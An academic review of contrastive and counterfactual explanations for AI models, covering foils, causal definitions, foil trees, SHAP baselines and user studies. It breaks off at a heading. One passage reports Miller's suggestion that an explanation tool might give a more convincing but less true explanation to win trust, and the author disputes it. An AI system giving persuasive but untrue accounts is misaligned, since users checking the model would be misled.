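For the third premise, Miller draws on the psychologist Denis Hilton, who diagrammed the causes in a short story about a fatal car accident. The story was only a few paragraphs long, but the diagram contained more than 20 events and 30 causes. Hilton also argued that explanation is a form of conversation, in which people should say only what is relevant and no more than necessary. The fourth premise comes from Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle, who argue that people attribute human traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect these agents to explain their behaviour the way people do.

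### Whether every why-question has a foil

Some philosophers deny that contrast is fundamental. Dennis Temple argued that "why P rather than Q?" just means "why P and not Q?", which is an ordinary question about a compound fact. Lipton replied that the contrastive question is easier to answer. In an example that Gijsbers discusses, Lipton went to see the play *Jumpers* on a night when *Candide* was also on. His preference for contemporary plays explains why he chose *Jumpers* over *Candide*, but not why he went out at all.

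Miller (2018), in *Contrastive Explanation*, makes the same point about software that identifies insects and spiders in images. Someone who knows only the number of wings can say that the software labelled an image a bee rather than a fly because the insect shown has four wings instead of two, but could not list every cause of the label. I think this is a convincing reply to Temple, because it shows that the two questions need different amounts of information.

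A different objection is that people can ask why something happened without any alternative in mind. Paul Humphreys gave the example of someone who sees copper burn with a green flame and wants to know why it is green, without wondering why it is not red. Gijsbers replies that this person is still contrasting green with other colours in general, but accepts that someone could insist on having no contrast in mind. That person would be asking for everything that made a difference to the flame, and nobody could give a complete answer.

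Gijsbers therefore treats a contrastive explanation as part of a full one and considers the rest of the dispute a disagreement about words. Even Lipton, whose difference condition Miller adopts, took no position on whether some explanations have no contrast.

The dispute only slightly weakens the case for contrastive tools, which requires only that many users have a foil in mind. Miller sometimes makes the stronger claim that research indicates people request only contrastive explanations. His survey also reports a more cautious view from Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, who think that people ask contrastive questions when something surprises them and plain ones when they are curious. Miller and colleagues say it is more accurate to call why-questions contrastive than to call explanations contrastive. That view allows for users' other questions, such as how large the training sample was.

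### Finding the foil

If a user asks only "why this price?", a tool could assume that the foil is any other price. Lipton considered and rejected this default, "why P rather than not-P?". According to Miller, Lipton showed that answering it requires giving all the causes of P, which a contrastive question is supposed to make unnecessary.

Lipton also argues that the default is too vague. There are many ways for something not to happen, so it is unclear what would have been different beforehand. If India had not had a famine one year, the reason might have been that there was no drought or that the government had stored more food. A specific foil narrows the question by holding fixed whatever the two cases share. Asking why India had a famine that year rather than in other years points to the drought, while asking why India had one rather than other countries with a drought points to the lack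 of stored food.

Miller's alternative, which he takes from Hilton, is to use the normal case as the default foil. If a patient asks why a system diagnosed glaucoma, an eye disease, the system could compare the patient with a typical person who does not have it. For the apartment, the normal case might be one of average size with an average number of bathrooms.

A SHAP chart already has a default foil of this kind, because its baseline is often the average prediction. In effect, the chart explains why the model made this prediction rather than the average one, whether or not the user asked that. Since the sign of a contribution can depend on the baseline, a tool that uses the wrong foil may give a feature the wrong sign for the user's question.

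People are good at guessing each other's foils from language and tone, but software has fewer cues. Miller admits that asking users for a foil may be difficult or even infeasible in some applications, and suggests that systems might infer it from what is abnormal about the case or from the user's gaze and gestures. Where users can state a foil, their choice also shows which part of the model they do not understand.

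Stating an alternative output may still not be enough to determine the answer. Suppose the buyer asks only why the price is $1,516,000 rather than $890,000, without mentioning another apartment. The model would give a price of $890,000 to an apartment with one bathroom and 800 square feet, to one with two bathrooms and 450 square feet, and even to one with three bathrooms and an implausible 100 square feet. In the last case, area would account for the whole difference in price. The buyer's question has a definite answer only because the buyer has seen a particular apartment.

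### Whether the difference is enough

Some experimental evidence supports the claim that people explain by citing differences. In a study by Seth Chin-Parker and Julie Cantelon, participants either described robots or explained why the robots belonged to a certain category. The describers mentioned more features, while the explainers concentrated on features that distinguished one category from another. The task resembles explaining a model's classification. But the result concerns only what people mention when they explain, and a listener might still have learned more from the longer description.

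There is also evidence that extra information can do harm. Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grade average from the number of hours he studied each week, which was either 3 or 31. When they added irrelevant details about the student, people made less extreme predictions in both cases. In a follow-up study, the effect disappeared when participants learned that the details had been picked at random. People seem to assume that whatever they are told is relevant. A chart with 12 bars might therefore make the one decisive feature look less important than it was.

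Another study in Miller's survey instead supports giving complete explanations. Kulesza and colleagues gave people song recommendations with explanations that varied in accuracy and in how many of the causes they covered. People understood the recommender best when the explanations were both accurate and complete, although these took more effort. They liked accurate but incomplete explanations least and asked for more clarification. The incomplete explanations were not contrastive, so they may have left out the causes people wanted to know. Even so, the study suggests that a complete explanation can be worth the effort for someone who wants to learn how a system works.

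Miller considers the objection that an AI model may have few enough causes to show them all in a chart. Miller replies that the number of causes is not the only problem, since people "seem to be cognitively wired to process contrastive explanations". This would be a good reason to give a contrastive explanation first, but it does not show that people are worse off if they can also see the other causes.

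The difference condition also doesn't determine which differences explain an outcome. Lipton acknowledges that two cases usually differ in several ways and that some of the differences may work against each other. The three-bathroom apartment has two more bathrooms than the ordinary one but 74 fewer square feet, and only the bathrooms help to explain its higher price. If the tool uses the ordinary apartment as the baseline, the bathrooms get a positive contribution and the area a negative one, so the signs can show which difference belongs in a contrastive explanation.

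### From conversation to software

Most of the research in the survey is about people explaining things to each other. De Graaf and Malle's reason for extending it to machines is plausible for a robot or a chatbot, which people may treat as having goals. It is weaker for a pricing formula, which few people would think has intentions. A listener can also ask a person follow-up questions, which most charts do not allow.

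Studies of software users offer more direct support. Miller cites Lim and Dey, who found that people often asked "why not" questions about applications that respond to their surroundings, and Haynes and colleagues, who found that users of a virtual aviation pilot particularly wanted information about contrast cases. These findings match the complaints of the designers at IBM, whose users wanted to know why a tool had not given a different answer. Together they show that people ask contrastive questions about software regardless of what they think it is.

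People's preferences in explanations are not always a good guide for designing tools. In experiments by Tania Lombrozo, participants explaining a patient's symptoms tended to prefer a single disease that accounted for all of them, even when a combination of diseases was more likely. The preference weakened when Lombrozo told participants how common each disease was, but it did not disappear. A medical tool that followed this preference would sometimes encourage the wrong diagnosis.

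Miller recognizes that a tool's aims can conflict with its user's. If a tool is meant to win trust, he writes, persuading people may in some cases matter more than giving the true cause. He suggests that a less likely but more convincing explanation may be better if it leads people to act in some positive way. I think this is a mistake for any tool that people use to check a model, because they would then trust it most when they had been misled.

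Miller's later work puts more weight on the user's judgment. In *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), he argues that people often ignore a system's recommendations or follow them blindly, and that explaining the recommendations has not reliably solved this. He proposes "evaluative AI", in which the tool gives evidence for and against each hypothesis the user is considering. A doctor choosing between three diagnoses would see the evidence for and against all three, instead of one recommended diagnosis and the reasons for it. This would make it much easier to identify the foil, since the doctor supplies the alternatives. The approach also requires the tool to separate positive from negative evidence. Miller does not test the approach in the paper.

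### From lay users to experts

Miller's survey is about everyday explanation, and its warnings about long causal chains mainly concern lay users. Miller and colleagues accuse AI researchers of building explanations for themselves instead of for the intended users. That is a good criticism of tools for the public, but it does not show that experts want the same explanations as everyone else. Yet Kleinau and colleagues cite Miller's survey to support a requirement for FINCH, a tool for experts.

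Contrastive explanations can hide faults that an auditor needs to find, because they leave out whatever the fact and the foil have in common. If a bank's model unfairly lowers the scores of everyone in a certain district, a comparison of two applicants from that district will never mention it. The apartment model has a similar fault. It ignores bedrooms, which is why the prediction is much too high, but explaining that one apartment has three bathrooms and the other has one does not reveal this. Someone checking the whole model needs to see its formula or test it on many cases.

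Contrast does help experts investigate a single failure. Lipton imagines a car that belches thick, black smoke. Many causes of the smoke also make the car run normally, so an owner with a complete explanation might remove something the engine needs. Asking why the car is smoking rather than running normally is more likely to lead to the fault. A developer can investigate a strange prediction in much the same way, by comparing it with a similar, sensible one.

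### Miller's formal definition

Miller defined contrastive explanation using structural causal models to make the idea precise enough for software. These models consist of variables and equations that determine some variables from others. Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl had already used them to define causes. Roughly, a set of facts is a cause if the outcome would not have occurred had those facts been different, possibly with some other facts held fixed, and if the set contains no unnecessary facts.

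Miller's example is the software that identifies insects and spiders. It labels an image only if all five features match a known type, and otherwise returns "unknown". For bees and flies, the features are:

| Feature | Bee | Fly |
|---|---|---|
| Legs | 6 | 6 |
| Stinger | yes | no |
| Eyes | 5 | 5 |
| Compound eyes | yes | yes |
| Wings | 4 | 2 |

Suppose a user asks why the software labelled an image a bee rather than a fly. Every feature in the bee column is a cause of the label, because changing any one of them would stop the software from returning "bee". Under the definition, a contrastive explanation pairs these causes with the causes of the label in an imagined case where the software returns "fly", and includes only the features whose values differ. The answer is that the image shows a stinger rather than none, and four wings rather than two. It omits the six legs, although they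 are a cause of the label, because a fly has six legs too.

Miller calls the result a contrastive cause. It must include as many of these differences as possible, and the foil must be something the model could have returned. A contrastive explanation leaves out what the user already knows. In another example, the software returns "unknown" for a spider with seven legs, and the user knows only that it has eight eyes and no stinger. The contrastive explanation is that the software returned "unknown" rather than "spider" because the image shows seven legs rather than eight. An ordinary explanation would mention only the seven legs and wouldn't show that the software required eight for a spider.

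The definition also covers questions about two real cases, such as why the software labelled one image a bee but another a fly. The buyer's question about the two apartments is of this kind, and so is the security analyst's question about why a tool flagged traffic after letting identical traffic through. Since the inputs were the same, the difference may lie in the tool, and Miller's definition allows an explanation to cite a change in the model.

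Under the definition, the explanation for the two apartments would include both the bathrooms and the area, because both differ and both affect the exact price. Unlike signed contributions, it would not show that the area affected the price in the opposite direction, or how large each effect was.

### A fault in the definition and its repair

McAreavey and Liu (2023), in *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations*, found that Miller's definition can give absurd answers. The fault comes from Halpern and Pearl's original definition of an ordinary explanation, which Miller built on and Halpern has since revised.

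In one of McAreavey and Liu's examples, a forest fire starts if lightning strikes, or if someone drops a match where there is spilled benzine, a flammable liquid. The listener knows that lightning struck but not whether anyone dropped a match, and is sure that if someone did, there was benzine too. Asked why there was a fire rather than no fire, most people would mention the lightning. Miller's definition does not give this answer but gives four others. One is that nobody dropped a match, which wrongly implies that dropping one would have prevented the fire.

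The problem arises because the listener considers it possible that someone dropped a match. In that situation, the fire would have started even without the lightning, so the lightning alone does not pass the original test for a cause in every possible situation. The original definition therefore accepts the lightning only together with a detail about the match or the benzine, such as that nobody dropped a match. Miller's version can then keep that detail and omit the lightning.

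McAreavey and Liu propose two repairs, each replacing the original definition of an ordinary explanation with a newer one. The first uses Halpern's revision, under which an explanation need only contain part of a cause but must be enough to bring about the outcome in every situation the listener considers possible. The second uses a definition by the philosopher Jan Borner, which lets an explanation omit part of a sufficient cause only if the listener is already certain of that part. Under both repaired versions, the lightning counts as an explanation of the fire and the absence of a match does not. However, the fire still counts as an explanation of itself.

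McAreavey and Liu also prove that, if the fact and the foil cannot both be true, Miller's definition and the two repairs follow the same procedure, which is to find partial explanations of the fact and of the foil and keep as many differences between them as possible. The procedure accepts any definition of an ordinary explanation, but its results are only as sensible as that definition. A tool that explains by contrast therefore still needs a sound way to identify the causes of a single prediction.

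## Contrastive explanations in tools and in tests with users

A tool could answer the buyer's question by showing that the expensive apartment has three bathrooms and the ordinary one has only one. This explanation is contrastive because it cites a difference between the fact and the foil. The tool could also show that the model would predict $890,000, the price of the ordinary apartment, for an apartment with two bathrooms and 450 square feet. This explanation is counterfactual because it gives an input that would have produced the other output.

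Contrastive and counterfactual explanations overlap, since you can list the differences between a case and its counterfactual. But the buyer already has an alternative to compare, the one they visited, whereas a counterfactual search would select one for them.

### Searching for a close counterfactual

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned the search for a counterfactual into a standard optimisation problem. Given a case x, a model f and a target output y′, the computer looks for the changed case x′ that solves

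min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is large when the model's output for x′ misses the target. The second is the distance between the original case and the changed one. The number λ (lambda) sets how much a miss matters compared with distance. The algorithm adjusts the input while the model's weights stay fixed, which is the reverse of training. If the output is still too far from the target, the algorithm increases λ and tries again. It also starts from several random points and keeps the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

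The explanation depends heavily on how the method measures distance. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation, a measure of how far its values typically lie from their median, and adding up the results. A feature that varies a lot can then change more for the same distance. Adding up absolute rather than squared changes also tends to leave most features unchanged, which shortens the explanation.

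Wachter and colleagues show how the choice of distance measure changes a counterfactual, using a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. One student had a grade average of 3.7, an exam score of 48 and an above-average prediction. When they used plain squared distance and allowed race only its two real values, the closest counterfactual with an average prediction had an impossible grade average of −1.6. With the distance they recommend, the grade average stayed at 3.7 and the exam score fell to 32.4.

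The counterfactuals for both black students in the example raised their exam scores and changed their race to white, which shows that the model's predictions depended on race. The counterfactuals for the three white students did not change their race, but Wachter and colleagues warn that race may still have affected those students' predictions, because a counterfactual shows only some of the things a prediction depends on.

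The apartment model shows how much can depend on the distance measure. The table lists three apartments that the model prices at $890,000 and their distances from the three-bathroom apartment. It counts 230 square feet as one unit of distance, about the median absolute deviation for the ten practice apartments that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used.

| Apartment | Distance if a bathroom counts as ½ | If it counts as 1 | If it counts as 2 |
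|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bathroom, 800 square feet | 1.3 | 2.3 | 4.3 |
| 2 bathrooms, 450 square feet | 1.7 | 2.2 | 3.2 |
| 3 bathrooms, 100 square feet | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

The search picks a different apartment in each column. It picks the one the buyer visited only if bathrooms have little weight, and an absurd one if they have a lot. The recommended formula can't set this weight because it divides by the median absolute deviation, which is zero for bathrooms, since eight of the ten practice apartments have one bathroom. DECE, Cheng and colleagues' tool for exploring counterfactuals, avoids this problem by adding 1 to the deviation.

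DECE also lets users restrict the search. A buyer who needs three bathrooms can fix that number, and a loan applicant can limit how far the credit score may move. The tool then returns several different counterfactuals, each changing only a few features, and rounds the values so that counts such as pregnancies or bathrooms stay whole numbers.

The same kind of search can produce results that explain nothing. *Semantics and explanation* (Browne and Swift, 2020) points out that researchers already used it to make adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that cause a model to misclassify them. In an image, these changes can be too small for a person to notice. Wachter and colleagues knew of the connection and argued that adversarial methods use unsuitable distance measures, which spread small changes over many pixels, and produce images unlike any real ones.

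Browne and Swift don't find this convincing. They cite work by Su and colleagues, who could usually make a network misclassify an image by changing a single pixel. The change was visible, but it didn't help anyone understand the label. Other researchers found that altered images could fool a network even after being printed and photographed, so such images can occur in the real world. Browne and Swift conclude that a counterfactual explains a decision only if it uses features that mean something to people, such as income rather than individual pixels. This is a good reason to expect counterfactuals to be more useful for explaining loan decisions than image labels.

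### Foil trees

A foil tree gives a short rule that separates the fact from the foil. It is the invention of van der Waa, Robeer and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive Explanations with Local Foil Trees*, and it works with any model that sorts cases into classes. Suppose a bank's model sorts loan applications into "approve", "review" and "reject", and it rejects an applicant with an income of $40,000 and debts of $8,000. The tool goes through eight steps:

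1. It records the fact, which is "reject".
2. It takes the foil from the user's question or picks one itself. Here the foil is "review".
3. It collects or generates similar applications and runs the model on them.
4. It trains a decision tree to tell "review" from every other output, giving the most similar applications the most weight.
5. It finds the leaf, or end point of the tree, that this application reaches.
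6. It finds the closest leaf for "review", counting the decision points in between.
7. It discards the conditions that both leaves share and merges any others that concern the same feature.
8. It puts the remaining conditions into words.

The tree might first check whether income is above $30,000 and then whether debts are below $5,000. The applicant passes the first check and fails the second, while an application in the "review" leaf passes both. The explanation therefore leaves out income and gives only the condition that debts would have to be below $5,000.

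In tests with four types of model on three data sets, the explanations had 1.33 conditions on average, although one data set had 13 features. The trees' agreement with the models averaged 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement. But for three of the four diabetes models, some explanations were empty because the tree did not distinguish the fact from the foil.

A foil tree only imitates the model, so an applicant who reduced the debts to $4,900 might still be rejected. A counterfactual avoids this problem because the search has already run the changed case through the model. The closest leaf may also cover very few cases or be wrong about many of them. Van der Waa and colleagues suggest choosing a more accurate leaf farther away, which would make some explanations longer. They used length as a stand-in for how easy the explanations are to understand and left tests with users for later.

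### Attribution with the foil as baseline

Attribution methods such as SHAP can answer a contrastive question if the foil serves as the baseline. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, argue that the person asking should choose the reference cases deliberately instead of leaving them as a technical setting. For example, to explain why grading software gave an essay a B+, they would compare it with essays that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with all essays.

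For the three-bathroom apartment, two buyers who have seen different one-bathroom apartments would get these answers, in dollars:

| Apartment the buyer has seen | Its predicted price | Contribution of bathrooms | Contribution of area | Difference in price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 bathroom, 800 square feet | 890,000 | +700,000 | −74,000 | +626,000 |
| 1 bathroom, 600 square feet | 690,000 | +700,000 | +126,000 | +826,000 |

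The right answer is different for each buyer. The first learns that the extra bathrooms make the apartment more expensive despite its smaller area, and the second learns that both the bathrooms and the area make it more expensive.

With a single foil, this method automatically omits whatever the fact and the foil have in common. Sarpong and Commey give an example with two features, where the output is 1 only if both features are 1. When both are 1, each feature contributes ½ compared with a case where both are 0. Compared with a case where only the first feature is 1, the first contributes 0 and the second contributes 1.

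When there are several reference cases, Merrick and Taly prove that the Shapley values are the averages of the values computed for each reference case separately. This holds for versions that take missing values from the reference cases, but not for SHAP's original conditional version. The average can differ greatly from the individual values. Averaged over the two apartments above, area contributes +$26,000, which is wrong for both buyers. In a model of bicycle rentals, Merrick and Taly found that the hour of the day contributed only 3 rentals on average, compared with 47 for temperature, yet the hour had the largest contribution in more than 60 percent of the individual comparisons. They suggest grouping reference cases that give similar contributions and reporting an average for each group.

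They also explained why a model rejected a loan applicant with a high income. In a comparison with all applicants, the applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each contributed 0.00 to the predicted risk of default. In a comparison with accepted applicants only, they contributed 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The bank accepts only 15 percent of applications, so most of the applicants in the first comparison had also been rejected. The number of recently opened accounts contributed the most in both comparisons.

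Even accepted applicants may be a poor comparison if their circumstances are very different from the customer's. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a customer with new accounts and no mortgage, who would learn little from a comparison with homeowners who have had accounts for years. Their method, CF-SHAP, uses counterfactuals close to the customer as the baseline. In their tests, these were the 100 most similar cases with the other outcome. This fits Lipton's requirement, reported by Miller, that fact and foil have largely similar histories so that the differences stand out.

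CF-SHAP also gives each feature an arrow that shows whether its value is lower or higher in the counterfactuals. This partly makes up for contributions not showing which way to change a feature. But an arrow points towards the foil, which is not always the direction that improves the prediction. If the ordinary apartment were the only counterfactual, the arrows would point to fewer bathrooms and more area. More area raises the price, so someone who wanted a lower price and followed only that arrow would get a higher one. Albini and colleagues tested how well their explanations suggest changes that would reverse an outcome, but they did so by computer, not with users.

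The average prediction, SHAP's usual baseline, can be an odd foil. Kumar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that there may be no case with the average prediction. If a model priced half of all apartments at $500,000 and half at $1,500,000, the average would be $1,000,000, a price that nobody familiar with the market would expect.

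### Why a language model chose one word over another

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting the next word, or part of a word, from a vocabulary of many thousands. If a tool highlights everything that made one word likely, much of what it highlights may have made other words likely too. In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) therefore ask why the model predicted a target word instead of a particular alternative, the foil.

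One of their methods erases the words of the input one at a time and measures how the model's preference for the target over the foil changes:

score of a word = (target − foil, with the word) − (target − foil, without the word)

Here "target" and "foil" stand for the probabilities that the model gives to the two words. Suppose a model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are", and a user wants to know why it did not choose "is". With invented probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

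| Erased word | "are" | "is" | Gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 60% | 10% | 50 | |
| keys | 20% | 50% | −30 | +80 |
| cabinet | 65% | 5% | 60 | −10 |
| to | 55% | 5% | 50 | 0 |

The word "keys" accounts for the choice of "are" over "is", and "cabinet" counts slightly against it, because a singular noun makes "is" more likely. Erasing "to" lowers both probabilities by the same amount, so its score is zero, whereas an ordinary explanation of "are" would have given it a positive score. The scores are signed contributions to the gap between the two words' probabilities, and a different foil, such as "were", could change them all.

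Erasing words takes one extra run of the model for each word, which becomes slow for long texts and many foils. Yin and Neubig therefore also propose using slopes to estimate how sensitive the gap is to each word without erasing anything. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi and colleagues, 2021) had already introduced a related method for models that sort texts into classes. It erases something from the text and uses only the part of the model's internal representation that separates the two classes in question. Methods like these could help with the IBM designer's complaint that highlighted keywords did not explain a text model's error, since the foil would be the correct answer.

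### Shorter explanations and what people thought of them

Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, tested contrastive explanations for belief-desire-intention (BDI) programs. A BDI program keeps a record of the situation (its beliefs), a set of goals to pursue (its desires) and the plans it has chosen (its intentions). An explanation lists the beliefs, goals and preferences that led to an action.

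In Winikoff's example, an agent can get coffee from a kitchen, a colleague's office or a shop. The kitchen requires a staff card, and the agent fetches its own. A full explanation of why it did so has six items:

- It wanted kitchen coffee.
- It had its own card.
- A staff card was available.
- The colleague with the coffee machine was out.
- It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
- It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

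If the user asks why the software fetched its own card rather than borrowing a colleague's, it gives only two reasons: it had its own card and preferred to use it. It drops the other reasons because it would have gone to the kitchen with either card.

Winikoff generated 1,000 random sets of agent goals and plans to measure how much shorter contrastive explanations were than full ones. Once a full explanation had more than about ten items, the median contrastive explanation stayed roughly the same length however long the full one grew.

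For the user study, Winikoff randomly assigned people recruited online to get full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. They read three scenarios about a pancake-making robot and three about a search-and-rescue drone. Winikoff excluded 30 people who failed attention checks and 27 whose answers about trust were inconsistent, leaving 104 in the analysis.

Every participant also saw both kinds of explanation side by side and said which they preferred. They preferred the contrastive one in two of the six scenarios and the full one in two others, and showed no significant preference in the remaining two. The groups did not differ significantly in how they rated the quality of their explanations or the level of detail.

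The results were clearer for trust, which was higher with contrastive explanations than with full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones, and median trust in the drone was 3.67 and 3.17. But people who got no explanation trusted the systems about as much as those who got contrastive ones. In two scenarios, people who got full explanations were less confident than people who got none that the system had done the right thing. So contrastive explanations may have helped mainly by avoiding the harm that full ones did.

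Winikoff also reports that contrastive explanations raised people's ratings of their own understanding, but only in one of six scenarios. One such result among six tests could easily be due to chance. The study did not test whether people could predict the agents' actions or notice their mistakes.

### Whether people understand more or decide better

Winikoff describes a study of automated driving by Omeiza and colleagues that compared contrastive explanations with ordinary answers to "why" questions. People who got contrastive explanations showed no significant difference in understanding, but they were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss. The improvement in assigning accountability makes sense if deciding who is to blame involves asking what else the vehicle could have done.

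Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI*, compared counterfactuals with no explanation. They asked 236 people to estimate house prices in the Netherlands with the help of an AI model. Each person got either no explanation, SHAP importance scores, a counterfactual with a single value for each feature, or a counterfactual with a range of values. The counterfactuals described a house that the model would price 50,000 lower.

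A counterfactual with ranges, or interval counterfactual, describes many changed cases at once. For the three-bathroom apartment, an example might be that the price would be at most $890,000 with one bathroom and between 700 and 800 square feet. A user can then see how much variation is possible, which they can't see from a single value.

The experiment had three parts. In the first, people saw 20 houses with the model's predictions and their group's explanations, and estimated the sale prices. In the second, they saw 20 houses without predictions or explanations, and estimated both the sale price and what the model would predict. In the third, they saw 30 houses and chose whether to rely on the model or on their own estimate. The table compares each group with the people who got no explanation.

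| Task | Importance scores | Single counterfactual | Interval counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating prices with the model's help | no significant difference | no significant difference | more accurate |
| Estimating prices without help | no significant difference | no significant difference | no significant difference |
| Guessing the model's prediction | no significant difference | no significant difference | no significant difference |
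| Choosing to rely on the model, all features shown | no significant difference | no significant difference | more often |
| Choosing to rely on the model, 3 of 10 features hidden | no significant difference | no significant difference | no significant difference |

Röber and colleagues treat accurate price estimates in the first part as a sign that people understood the model. I think these estimates measure decision quality instead, because everyone could see the model's prediction and do well just by staying close to it. Guessing what the model will predict tests understanding more directly, and no explanation helped people do that.

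Röber and colleagues also call interval counterfactuals superior to the other explanations, but the three kinds did not differ significantly from one another. Single counterfactuals came fairly close to significance in the first part (p = 0.079), so the two kinds of counterfactual may not be very different. Single counterfactuals may still help users, but any benefit was too small or uncertain to detect with groups of this size.

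Relying more on the model probably helped people in this experiment, since they tended to make larger errors when they relied on their own judgment. With a worse model, it would harm their decisions. Röber and colleagues did not vary the model's accuracy, so they cannot say whether people shown interval counterfactuals would have noticed when to stop following it.

Earlier studies of single counterfactuals also disagree. Röber and colleagues cite several in which the counterfactuals improved people's performance on tasks, and others in which they did not. People's ratings of how useful or satisfying the explanations were have been more consistently positive. There are few studies to go on. According to a review by Delaney and colleagues, only 7 percent of papers that propose a method for generating counterfactuals test it with users in any way.

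### How tools obtain the foil

*Contrastive Explanations for Argumentation-Based Conclusions* (2021) points out that when a question leaves out the foil, a tool needs a rule for finding it. Van der Waa and colleagues use the model's second most likely class, which is easy to compute, but they admit that it may not be the contrast the user has in mind. A doctor who sees a diagnosis of flu may want to know why it is not pneumonia, even if the model ranked a cold second.

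If the user does not name a foil, Winikoff's software finds every action the agent could have taken instead and keeps any item that belongs in the explanation for at least one of them. The answer is unlikely to leave out what the user wanted to know, but it is longer, which reduces some of the advantage of contrast.

A tool can also let the user name the foil. Miller notes that MYCIN, an early medical program, allowed questions of the form "Why didn't you do X?" The method in *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) lets users specify the alternative outcome they care about and calculates Shapley values from reference cases relevant to that outcome. Naming the foil works well for people who know what they want to compare and can state it in a form the software accepts.

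Language models could make this easier by working out the comparison from an ordinary question. Chari, Seneviratne and colleagues (2025), in *MetaExplainer*, trained one to turn questions about a diabetes model into instructions for explanation software. One example asks why a 60-year-old woman with a body mass index of 28 is "more likely to have Diabetes". The language model has to classify this as a contrastive question and extract the age and body mass index. It scored only 59 percent at extracting such conditions, on a measure that penalises both wrong and missing items. Even a perfect extraction would not identify the foil here, because the question does not specify whom the woman is being compared with.

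Chari and colleagues asked 20 students and researchers who worked with AI to rate the explanations. More than 90 percent said the tool helped them trust the AI, but only 67 percent said it met their overall needs. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell from these ratings whether working out the contrast from the question made the explanations better.

Another approach is to guess what the user believes. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca and colleagues, 2024) tests explanations of why the AI's answer differs from the one a person would probably give. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved people's ability to make decisions on their own more than explanations of the AI's answer alone did, without making their decisions less accurate. This is more encouraging than the results on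 trust and preference, because people keep the skill when the AI is gone. The approach depends on predicting people's answers well enough.

### When the foil is wrong

An accurate explanation can still mislead if it uses the wrong foil, meaning it contrasts the outcome with a different alternative from the one the user has in mind. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, give the example of Elmo, who drank water because he was thirsty. A listener who wondered why he didn't drink tea would immediately notice that this doesn't answer the question, but the user of a complicated model often can't tell when an explanation uses the wrong foil.

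Suppose a tool compares the three-bathroom apartment with a 600-square-foot one, but the buyer is thinking of the 800-square-foot one. The tool shows that area raised the price by $126,000. The buyer, who knows that the three-bathroom apartment is smaller than the 800-square-foot one, may conclude that the model predicts higher prices for smaller apartments. The calculation is right, but nothing on the chart would correct the buyer's mistake.

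Winikoff's study suggests that people dislike explanations with the wrong foil. In one scenario, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula. The contrastive explanation compared this with tossing the pancake in the air, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. People preferred the full explanation. Winikoff thinks that many of them had not considered tossing it and wanted to know why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment. He proposed this interpretation after seeing the results, and the study did not vary the foil to test it.

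Winikoff recommends letting users state the foil themselves. Jacovi and colleagues see an advantage in explanations that name their foil, because people tend to assume one if none is given and may assume the wrong one. In the apartment example, the tool would only need to add "compared with a one-bathroom apartment of 600 square feet". The buyer could then see that this was the wrong apartment for the comparison and ask the tool to use the other one.

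## What makes a case or a feature unusual

A tool that uses the normal case as its default foil has to point out what was unusual about a case, which is also what FINCH's experts wanted to know, so it needs a definition of "unusual". Psychologists and philosophers have studied the related question of how abnormality, meaning a departure from what is usual or expected, affects what people call a cause.

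### Why people name abnormal conditions as causes

A fire needs a spark, fuel and oxygen, but people usually say the spark caused it. The philosopher John Stuart Mill thought we had no philosophical right to single out one condition. Germund Hesslow, whose theory Miller describes, replied that the choice cannot be arbitrary, because different people tend to make the same one. In Hesslow's theory, an explanation accounts for a difference between one object and a set of others, the reference class. If one barn burned down and its neighbours did not, oxygen cannot explain the difference, because all the barns had it. Hesslow thought the best explanation was the one that highlighted the most differences.

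*Knowledge-Based Causal Attribution* (Hilton and Slugoski, 1986) proposed the abnormal conditions model, in which people explain an event by choosing, from all the conditions it required, one that is abnormal given what the speaker and listener both know. The space shuttle Challenger's faulty seals are an example. The model competed with Harold Kelley's theory that people identify causes by noticing what regularly accompanies an effect. Regularity alone cannot explain why people don't name oxygen as the cause of a fire, since oxygen is present at every fire. The experiment about George's assault, in *Attribution in Conversational Context*, supports the model's claim that the choice depends on what the listener knows.

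Kahneman and Miller (1986), in *Norm Theory*, explain how something comes to seem abnormal. (This is Dale Miller, not Tim Miller.) They argue that people often work out what is normal only after an event. The event brings to mind similar memories and imagined alternatives, and these form the norm. In their model,

normality of a value = availability of that value ÷ availability of the most available value

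Availability is how readily something comes to mind. If a small apartment makes someone think of one bathroom eight times as readily as three, one bathroom has a normality of 1 and three bathrooms a normality of ⅛.

Abnormality in this sense differs from low probability. Kahneman and Miller imagine a diner who sees a guest at the next table wince on tasting the soup. A second guest then stifles a cry over the same soup. The diner may not have predicted the cry but is not very surprised by it, because it brings the wince to mind.

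Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had earlier studied how people imagine that an accident never happened. Participants read about Mr Jones, who died in a crash on his way home. In one version he had left work early, and in another he had taken an unusual, scenic route. When participants completed the family's thought "if only…", they tended to change whichever detail was unusual. According to Miller, they did not simply change the least probable event in the story.

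### Breaking a rule

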